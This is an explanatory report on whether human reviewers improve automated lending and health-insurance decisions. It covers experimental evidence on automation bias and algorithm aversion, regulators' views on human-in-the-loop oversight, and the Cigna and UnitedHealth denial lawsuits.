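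The slower pace of human review is a weak reason to prefer it, because a bank can also slow its software. It could cap the number of refusals the software sends in a day, or hold them all when the refusal rate jumps. Either would slow the damage without making each applicant wait for an officer. Slowness also helps only if somebody is looking for a pattern. If ten officers divided the files and never compared their decisions, all 3,000 refusals could still go out, spread over two and a half weeks.

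### Being judged by a machine

Some lawmakers object to machine judgement even when it is accurate. France's data protection law of 1978 opened by saying that computing must not harm "human identity". It also barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. On this view, people deserve to have another person consider their case, and a computer's refusal can be insulting even when it is correct.

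Some experimental evidence suggests that people find machine decisions less fair. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) studied decisions about staff in four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. People thought the process was less fair when an algorithm decided, largely because they believed it ignored context and qualities that are hard to measure. Min Kyung Lee (2018) asked people to read about a management decision made by either a manager or an algorithm. They considered the algorithm's decisions less fair for hiring and evaluating workers, but about as fair as the manager's for assigning work and drawing up schedules.

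These studies compare a human with an algorithm, but a regulator more often has to choose between an algorithm alone and an algorithm with a reviewer. Züger and colleagues cite research in which people initially trusted a decision more if it had a human in the loop. Waldman and Martin (2022) tested something close to the regulator's choice by asking people to rate the legitimacy of hypothetical public decisions. Adding a human in the loop made automated decisions seem more legitimate even when they were likely to contain serious errors, so a reviewer can reassure the public about an unreliable system.

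People's reactions also depend heavily on the result of the decision. In an online experiment with 590 people, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) found that participants rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. This affected their ratings more than learning that the algorithm was badly biased against some groups. Across ten studies, Yalcin and colleagues (2022) found that customers were less pleased with an approval from an algorithm than with one from a person. Who decided made less difference to their reaction to a refusal, perhaps because it is easy to blame either one. If patients react the same way, the rule that software may approve treatment but only a clinician may deny it requires a person for the decisions where having one affects patients' feelings less. Supporters of the rule therefore need a different justification, such as preventing wrongful denials.

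People do not always prefer human decisions to automated ones. Araujo and colleagues (2020) gave 958 people in the Netherlands scenarios about health, justice and the media. Participants often rated automated decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found in two experiments that people considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave reasons people could follow. People may therefore mostly miss a chance to speak and a clear explanation, which a firm could provide in other ways.

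A practice can be disrespectful without anyone minding, so none of this settles whether a machine's judgement is an affront. Human decisions can also be disrespectful. An applicant who has met prejudice from loan officers may feel less insulted by a form. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), suggests that people might be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

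### A person is easier to inspect than a model

An insurance examiner can check in an afternoon whether each medical denial includes the name and licence number of a suitable clinician. Checking whether the insurer's model is accurate could take months, because the examiner would need the data, statisticians and some way of finding out which denials were wrong.

Human review is also easier to write into law than a required level of accuracy. "A clinician must approve the denial" fits in a sentence and will still make sense after the insurer replaces its software. To require a level of accuracy, legislators would have to define an error, choose a test and set a threshold, and the industry would fight over all three. This probably helps explain why so many rules call for human oversight. Crootof and colleagues, who describe the usual approach as "slap a human in it", cite a count of more than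 forty government policies that require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions.

No regulator seems to have admitted to this motive, so it is an inference. It would also be a poor reason on its own, because a signature shows only that a reviewer was present. An examiner who accepts the signature has checked the easiest part of the process but learned little about the decisions.

### Nine jobs for one reviewer

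These reasons call for different people doing different things. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a human in the loop might have, and one person can have several of them:

| Role | Purpose | An example at Ruth's bank |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve the decision | An officer notices the other Ruth Pickering |
| Resilience | Cope when the system fails | A manager switches off the model after a bad data delivery |
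| Justificatory | Make the decision legitimate by giving reasons | An officer writes an explanation of the refusal |
| Dignitary | Respect the person affected | An officer phones Ruth and listens |
| Accountability | Take liability or blame | An officer signs the refusal |
| Stand-in | Show that the firm has acted, or represent human values | The bank points to its officer when customers complain about AI |
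| Friction | Slow the process | Officers read files one at a time |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | The bank keeps an officer it no longer needs |
| Interface | Help people use the system | An employee helps Ruth with the web form |

A bank that wants human review to correct errors should probably give its best officers the doubtful cases and plenty of time. If the aim is to treat applicants with dignity, everyone who is refused may need someone to talk to, even when the refusal is plainly right. The head of credit risk is a better choice than a junior officer to be accountable for decisions. A kind employee with no power to change anything can do well as the person applicants talk to, but can't correct errors.

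Rules that require human review often don't say what it is for. Article 22 of the GDPR gives customers a right to "human intervention", and the accompanying rights to comment and to contest the decision suggest that the reviewer should be able to change it. Colorado's law on medical denials is clearer, since it requires clinical competence, which implies that the clinician is there to correct mistakes. But a clinician could give the "approval" it requires just by accepting responsibility. If an examiner found that clinicians spent 30 seconds on each file, whether they had done their job would depend on whether the legislature meant them to correct mistakes or to accept responsibility. Züger and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to fulfil these roles in practice when legal requirements and workplace instructions are this vague.

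Crootof and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A policymaker sees that software handles unusual cases badly and that people handle them better, and adds a person, assuming that the combination will have the strengths of both. But adding a person creates new problems, because people work differently beside a machine. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to set rules for the whole system of people and software, and cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models.

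### Supervisors who doubt the reviewer

Breeden told a central bankers' conference in June 2026 that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She said that relying on a human in the loop for everything such agents do was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be needed. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called the speech a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

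Breeden was talking about AI agents that trade or make payments, which may take many small actions for each task. Her remark does not imply that human review is unrealistic for a medical denial, which is a single decision with serious consequences.

Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports a warning from executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally. They say human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text or other content). They want firms to allocate responsibility for the whole process, as firms would have done before adopting the technology. An earlier version of the article named the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for securities regulators, instead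 of the FSB, so it is safer not to treat the remark as IOSCO's view.

Britain already has a way to hold someone responsible for a process. Under its Senior Managers Regime, financial firms must name the executives responsible for their main activities. In 2018 a botched computer migration at the bank TSB locked many customers out of their accounts. In 2023 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to ensure that the bank properly supervised its outsourced work on the migration. The regulator could hold him responsible even though he had not approved individual customers' transactions.

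In a June 2026 consultation, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) lists six common forms of human oversight and expects firms to choose among them according to the risk and other circumstances. It says human approval of every decision "might be appropriate" where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim. For loan denials, its example of oversight is a customer appeal. The FSB thus suggests much the same division as American law, with a person involved before the decision in health insurance and, at most, after it in lending. It wants all overseers to have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

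For highly autonomous agents, the FSB suggests that people set the boundaries and manage the overall effects. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* explains that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them. It describes a large bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An AI agent proposes new detection rules, and analysts approve each one before the bank uses it. This keeps analysts in the loop for the rules, though no team could read all the signals. The bank says the system helped cut fraud losses by more than 20%. The FSB adds that software may have to do much of the monitoring, but that firms and individuals remain accountable.

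Doubts about having a human review every case go back to at least 2019, when an expert group advising the European Commission wrote that human intervention in every decision cycle was in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

Financial firms often say the same, although they have an obvious interest in needing fewer reviewers. At roundtables in late 2025, participants told the Bank of England (2026) that agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what systems may do. In February, members of the Bank's advisory group of outside experts expected the practice to come under increasing strain (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). In June, they still listed a human in the loop as one safeguard, alongside adversarial testing and documented decisions, so they seem to consider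 it useful but insufficient.

### What regulators require and what they tolerate

Few rules require a person to act before a refusal takes effect. The clearest examples are the state laws on medical denials and the Medicare Advantage rule. EU data protection law and ERISA guarantee human involvement only afterwards, and US lending law does not guarantee it at all.

Other documents fall in between, encouraging oversight but letting each firm choose its form. The FSB's final report, published on 15 October 2026, recommends human supervision in proportion to each system's risk, complexity and autonomy, and its 12 practices are voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). IOSCO's toolkit for supervisors, published in May, is also non-binding, as Regulation Tomorrow (2026) notes. The software company ipushpull says the toolkit describes four levels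 of oversight, the last of which is "human-out-of-the-loop". A supervisor who uses that scale recognises that some systems run without a reviewer, but does not necessarily approve of them.

Voluntary guidance can still put pressure on firms. The law firm Linklaters (2026) expects that supervisors may use the FSB's practices to judge whether firms are meeting their existing duties. A cautious compliance department might then add a human reviewer, even though no rule requires one, because examiners will recognise that safeguard most easily.

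Some of these reasons are better documented than others. The Commission's papers from the 1990s record the wish to let people take part in decisions and the fear of blind reliance on computers. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice described Article 22 as protection against the particular risks of automated processing, including discrimination. Medicare's rule and Becker's argument show the concern for individual circumstances. The claims that regulators want someone to blame, or something easy to inspect, come mainly from scholars and people in the industry.

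The idea that regulators prefer human review is also partly an inference. Nobody seems to have compared how regulators treat otherwise identical products with and without a human reviewer, or measured whether those with one are approved faster or investigated less. In Europe, at least, the law favours involving a person, because its ban on automated decisions doesn't cover decisions that a person has genuinely made.

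## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of a system's mistakes, but they also overturn correct decisions. They tend to improve decisions overall when they have relevant information that the system lacks. The best evidence comes from lending, where researchers have run randomised experiments on real loans. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on insurers' reviewers. People usually quote appeal figures instead, but these are poor evidence of how often insurers are wrong.

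### Why people follow a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. An officer makes an error of commission by refusing Ruth Pickering on the software's recommendation, although her credit file lists an address where she has never lived. An officer makes an error of omission by approving an obviously forged payslip because the software didn't flag it.

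Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) used a simple flight simulator to test whether students miss events that a computer fails to flag. Students who watched the instruments unaided noticed 97% of the events that needed a response. Others had a computer that usually alerted them, and they noticed only 59% of the events it didn't flag.

Experience helps reviewers catch a system's mistakes, but they still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists a series of mammograms, each with a suggested classification that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

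Language models can have a similar effect. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

Time pressure probably makes the bias worse. If checking the software's answer takes 20 minutes and accepting it takes a few seconds, an officer with a long queue has a good reason to accept it. The social psychologist Nicolas Spatola argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) that productivity targets can make it rational to defer to the software. In Spatola's own research, tools that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time and later to miss even obvious errors.

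People are also bad at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, a task resembling baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A loan officer whose software is nearly always right is in much the same position as the volunteers when tools were rare.

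A convincing explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Software could give Ruth's officer a fluent and sensible account of why a past default on a car loan matters, even though the default belongs to the other Ruth Pickering.

Practice may not solve the problem either. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people didn't learn to ignore poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

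Some people make the opposite mistake and reject a system's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. A bank can have both problems at once if one officer approves everything the system recommends and another distrusts it on principle.

### Better than the person or better than the software?

Suppose a loan officer working alone makes the right decision 70% of the time, the software alone 85%, and the two together 80%. A vendor could truthfully report that the software improved the officer's decisions, even though the bank would have made fewer mistakes by letting the software decide alone.

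*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision rather than create something, such as a text. The combination tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better.

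The average covers very different tasks, from spotting fake reviews to reading scans, and the AI systems tested are now several years old. In many of the experiments, participants had only the information given to the AI. A loan officer who can phone the applicant has an advantage those participants lacked.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested that advantage on professional radiologists. On average, they performed better when given information about the patient that the AI lacked, but not when given the AI's predictions. They gave too little weight to the AI's prediction and too much to their own reading. The researchers concluded that a hospital would usually do better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have a radiologist decide with the AI's help.

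### Human underwriters against software

The largest randomised comparison in lending comes from a big American car lender that introduced automated underwriting in 2013. It randomly assigned each of about two million applications to either the software or its human underwriters, which led to some 140,000 loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the software's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate (a difference of 1.6 percentage points).

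For simple, low-risk loans, the underwriters did about as well as the software. They did worse on riskier and more complicated ones, such as loans to people with low incomes and little credit history. Those are the cases where a bank might most want a person to take over.

Part of the trouble was that the underwriters were bidding against other lenders for loans that car dealers had arranged, so a cautious offer could lose the deal. The company placed extra restrictions on risky customers who borrowed more than 125% of the car's value, for example more than $12,500 against a $10,000 car. Jansen and colleagues found that underwriters made unusually cheap loans to risky borrowers just below that limit. Three years later, the software's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. The underwriters may have understood the risks well but wanted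 to win the business.

The experiment compared software alone with people working without its recommendation, so it doesn't show what would have happened if an underwriter had reviewed the software's decisions. It also measured only the results of loans that the company made, so an applicant like Ruth, whom the lender wrongly refused, would not appear in the profit or default figures. The software also set interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher, which benefited the lender but not its customers.

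### Lenders who can adjust the score

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) came closer to testing human review. The researchers worked with a company that sells credit scores to suppliers that let their business customers pay later. The company's model recommended a credit limit for each customer. In December 2018, the researchers gave half of the 428 suppliers an on-screen slider to raise or lower the limit to reflect what they knew.

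Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. The gain came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The extra discretion made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

The suppliers' notes suggest why it helped. In one note, a customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start. Credit files don't contain that sort of information, though a struggling customer's promise is not always reliable.

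Discretion made payment worse where several suppliers competed for the same customer. Suppliers with the slider also saw a much larger rise in orders, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. Those overrides were bad by the model's standard, but a sales director might think the extra orders justified the risk.

These results deserve some caution because two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board. Suppliers without the slider could also depart from the recommended limit, and before the experiment the average gap between the limit and the actual loan was 62%. The experiment therefore compared more discretion with less, and cannot show how the model would have done with no human involvement.

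### Loan officers with the final say

At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers made the lending decisions until 2020, when an AI system took over completely. The company brought officers back in mid-2023 because a new cap on interest rates meant it could no longer charge risky customers enough to cover the losses, and because it wanted to serve businesses that were harder to judge from data. The AI now recommends whether to lend and on what terms. An officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

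*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. It compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the loan would have earned on the AI's terms. The officers added a little profit on average but reduced it on about 43% of the loans. Another draft of the paper finds that they slightly reduced profit on average, so the direction of the average effect seems to depend on details of the calculation. Nobody could observe what borrowers would have done on the AI's terms, and the sample leaves out everyone the officers refused.

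Profit was higher, by roughly 0.2 to 0.5% of the loan amount, where the officer's notes recorded facts that were hard to put in a database. For instance, an officer might note that the borrower's family would help with repayments, or that a lawsuit had an innocent explanation.

Profit was lower when the officer and borrower came from the same town, or when the officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues. Each was associated with a loss of about 0.6 to 1%. Officers also did worse at the busiest times of day and around national holidays, which the researchers attribute to mental fatigue. Asking borrowers for financial data that the AI had already analysed was also associated with worse results, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the officers distrusted the AI.

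In July 2024, the lender began to judge officers partly on how many of their loans defaulted. After that, personal ties and sales pressure harmed their decisions less, and their notes became more valuable, but fatigue and distrust of the AI harmed their decisions more. Better incentives can make officers care about the right outcome without making tired officers more alert.

Other experiments have had more encouraging results. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had human evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together, varying how much information the evaluators had about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, which is uncommon, judging by the meta-analysis.

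The gains came from a small number of corrections. In an interview with Arizona State University, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that evaluators who disagreed with it too often made decisions worse. They did best when they overrode it because its reasons did not fit together. In Ruth's case, the reasons might list her long record of payments as a strength alongside a recent default. Showing the reasons did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but it helped them choose the right cases to override. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

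*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025), by two of the same researchers, reports a similar result at an Asian microloan company. Evaluators did best when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and the machine's explanation. With both, they reconsidered their first impressions, and their decisions showed less gender bias. This seems to conflict with the finding that explanations make people accept wrong answers. The results may differ because these evaluators had enough other information to check the explanation against.

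A human reviewer can also be useful without catching any mistakes. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large European savings bank, compared investment advice from AI alone with advice on which a human banker had the final say. The banker did not make the advice worse, and customers followed it more readily, mostly because a person's involvement made it more appealing. They earned more as a result.

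### Do reviewers prevent discrimination?

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a biased system from causing biased decisions. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. In each of 12 rounds, the bankers chose between two loan applicants and the human resources staff chose between two job applicants.

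The applicants were real people whom the researchers had tested beforehand. They had received money in a game and decided how much to pay back, which stood in for repaying a loan. They had added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. Participants earned more if they picked people who repaid more or added faster.

About a third of the participants chose without help, and another third got recommendations from software that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got recommendations from software that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate.

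The warning made little difference, as participants were just as likely to follow the biased software as the fair software. Those without software tended to favour women. Participants with the fair software did not show this preference, but they were still biased over nationality. Those with the biased software discriminated against women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues found that even when the software rated one applicant clearly higher, participants picked that person only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the software. The researchers therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Participants rejected much of the software's good advice but still adopted some of its prejudice, partly because they followed it more often when its ratings matched their own preferences.

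The experiment used a repayment game rather than real bank loans, and participants could not phone anyone or ask for documents. It is therefore better evidence about people who compare two profiles on a screen than about an officer who investigates a case. Many reviewers do work from a screen, though. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants described pressures that would exist in a real bank. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

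The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, also warned in a 2025 paper, citing wider evidence, that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful decisions, often because the reviewer has too little control over the system. Ben Green's critique of oversight policies starts from the same weakness.

### What insurance appeals can show

People often use appeal results to measure how many health insurance denials are wrong. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials they reconsidered. People with plans sold through HealthCare.gov appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims that year and won about 44% of those appeals.

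Reversals on appeal don't establish that Medicare Advantage insurers are wrong in four denials out of five, because they cover only the denials that were appealed. Patients who sued UnitedHealth in 2023 relied on the share of denials reversed on appeal when they alleged that its software had an error rate of 90%.

Of 1,000 typical Medicare Advantage denials, patients appeal 117 and win 96 of those appeals. Nobody has re-examined the other 883 denials, so the reversal rate cannot show how often the insurers were wrong. Their error rate could be anywhere from about 10%, if all 883 were correct, to 98%, if all were wrong.

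The denials that people appeal are also unlikely to be typical. Doctors are probably more willing to spend an hour on the paperwork when the insurer has made an obvious mistake than when their request was weak, which pushes the reversal rate above the overall error rate. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can, so the figures omit many wrong denials.

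A reasonable denial may still be reversed, for example because the doctor left a test result out of the original request and sent it with the appeal. An insurer may also uphold its own denial when that denial was wrong. The HealthCare.gov figures cover many disputes over billing and excluded services, so their lower reversal rate does not show that those insurers make fewer mistakes.

A better method is to have independent experts check a random sample of denials. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did this in a 2022 report on 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Reviewers examined 250 prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019 and estimated that 13% of such denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. The same office had earlier found that about 75% of appeals against denials succeeded. The figures come from different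 years, but the gap between them suggests how misleading a reversal rate can be.

Even 13% is a lot of people when insurers deny millions of requests. The inspector general also checked 250 refusals to pay for treatment that patients had already received, and estimated that 18% were wrong. Most of those errors happened because staff overlooked something during their review, such as a document in the file, or because the insurer had set up its systems incorrectly.

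None of these figures measures how much reviewers improve on the software. Medicare has long required a suitable professional to review medical denials, so a human reviewer had already approved many of the denials that patients overturned. To measure the reviewer's contribution, an insurer would have to record what its software recommended, what the clinician decided and what an independent expert later thought, including for cases that nobody appealed.

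### When a reviewer helps

Reviewers help most when they have information that the system lacks. The suppliers with the slider improved on the model only for companies on which it had little data, and the Chinese loan officers did better when they learned about a borrower's family or lawsuit. If a bank shows its officer only the data that the model uses, the officer has to analyse that data better than the model does, and the car-loan results suggest that this is unlikely.

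Reviewers are also more likely to catch a mistake if they can recognise it from the file. Ruth's officer can see that two dates of birth do not match without knowing any statistics. But nobody can tell from a file that her true risk of default is 4% when the model estimates 9%. Many of the model's errors will be like this, and an officer who tries to correct them by instinct is mostly guessing.

Feedback is the hardest condition to meet in lending. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but a loan officer may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and never learns whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they did not know how well they or the AI had performed. Without that knowledge, an officer who overrides the software badly can keep doing so with growing confidence.

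Review tends to make outcomes worse when officers stand to gain from a particular answer, are tired, or override the system out of general distrust. These problems can outweigh good information. A Chinese loan officer from the borrower's hometown might know more about the business than anyone else at the company, but loans were still less profitable when the officer and borrower came from the same town.

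Limiting what the reviewer can do is not an easy fix. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone while an AI system removed some of the unsafe options. Reducing the options from six to four or two did not improve people's decisions. They did better only when the system left a single option, and in that case they were mostly confirming its choice.

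### As the models improve

A more accurate model leaves the reviewer with fewer mistakes to find, and the research on rare targets suggests that the reviewer will miss a larger share of them. Suppose an officer at Ruth's bank reads 24 files a day. If the model is wrong in one case out of ten, the officer handles two or three mistaken files a day and has reason to stay alert. If it is wrong in one case out of 500, the officer handles about one a month.

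Recruiters seem to relax in this way. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each and gave them AI of varying quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and assessed the applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

Wrong overrides also become more of a problem as the model improves. When an officer disagrees with a model that is right 99 times out of 100, the officer is probably wrong, unless they have information the model lacked. If officers reverse even 2% of its correct decisions, they will create more errors than they could remove. This weakens the case for having someone read every file, though whether a particular review step is worthwhile is a separate calculation.

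Human review would still be useful with a better model, because some mistakes have little to do with the model's quality. A better model would still have refused Ruth, since the credit bureau had sent the bank another woman's default. A bank officer who speaks to her can find that error.

A model can also become less accurate without anyone changing it. A credit model trained on borrowers from 2015 to 2019 had no examples of a government closing every restaurant in the country, as many did in 2020. An underwriter might have asked how a café owner with an excellent credit record would make the next payment, even though the bank's accuracy figures from the year before would not have shown any need to ask.

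## When is human review only a formality, and who takes the blame?

Human review is a formality when the reviewer approves decisions without the evidence, time or authority to change them. Patients have accused two of America's largest health insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, of running reviews like this. Both companies deny it, and no court has yet decided who is right. California, Colorado and the European Union have each written a test for what a human reviewer must be able to do. The tests serve different purposes, so a very rushed reviewer could fail one and arguably pass another.

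### Cigna's batch denials

Denying a claim on medical grounds can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, because a nurse screens it and a doctor reviews it. Former executives gave that figure to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom that investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum in 2023. Paying for a cheap test therefore used to cost Cigna less than denying the claim. In 2010 the company recruited Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, to find savings, and his team built a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

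PxDx compares each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna covers a particular test. If the diagnosis is on the list, the software approves payment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, for denial. Former employees said the medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former employee told ProPublica.

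Internal documents recorded more than 300,000 such denials over two months in 2022. The medical directors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

The 60,000 included a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, who had pain in his bones. The test found a vitamin D deficiency, but the doctor signed a letter from Cigna stating that the test was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. An independent doctor overturned the denial seven months after the test.

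In a public reply, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said the process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, paid the vast majority of claims automatically and led to denials of less than 1% of all its claims. The review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied test. Cigna also told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. However, it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, and neither reply gives another figure for the time per case.

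The point about matching software could be a reasonable defence. If a policy covers chemical peels only for certain skin conditions, comparing two codes may settle the claim. In that case, the insurer should tell the patient that a rule excluded the treatment. Van Terheyden's letter put a doctor's name to a medical judgement, but if the former employees are right, no doctor had made it. Maryland's insurance regulator said that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to meet the state's requirement to be objective and flexible in each case.

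Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so the order does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. According to Courthouse News, however, Drozd rejected the idea that a plan's promise of a medical director's decision is kept as long as the director "pushes the button", because on the facts alleged that reading would conflict with the plan's plain language.

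The judge allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests to proceed, along with some claims under California's unfair competition law. The claims for unpaid benefits failed because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Drozd also accepted that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge PxDx. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken ERISA.

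By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and making the last brief on that question due in March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

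A reviewer who does open the file can still be pressured to stop. Debby Day, a doctor who worked at Cigna for nearly 15 years, reviewed requests that nurses had prepared. In one, a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. She told Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, that managers tracked the doctors' minutes and in 2020 warned her to work faster or risk dismissal. Cigna said it expected its doctors to review cases thoroughly and independently. No court has tested Day's account, but in her account, a reviewer with the skill to catch errors and the formal authority to correct them was judged on her speed.

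### UnitedHealth's predicted discharge dates

The dispute in the UnitedHealth case is about how freely employees could depart from a prediction. The company's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care they will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth used it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans.

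Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry. Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in a suit filed in Minnesota in November 2023.

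The allegation about staff comes from the health news site STAT. It reported that managers had given clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

A 1% margin is very small. Suppose an employee oversees 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days, or 850 days in total. Even if managers measured only the total, the employee would have just eight and a half days to spare. One patient who needed nine more days for an infected wound would use up the whole margin, and another patient could then stay longer only if someone else went home early.

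UnitedHealth replies that the tool is merely "a guide". That description of the software and the allegation about the target could both be true. nH Predict would not have prevented an employee from approving a twentieth day, but an employee with a 1% target would have had a strong personal reason not to.

The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, which makes the 90% error rate they drew from appeals an even poorer guide to how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

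In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts and its duty of good faith, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce a wide range of documents, granting at least part of six of the plaintiffs' seven requests, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Those documents may show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to people who missed it.

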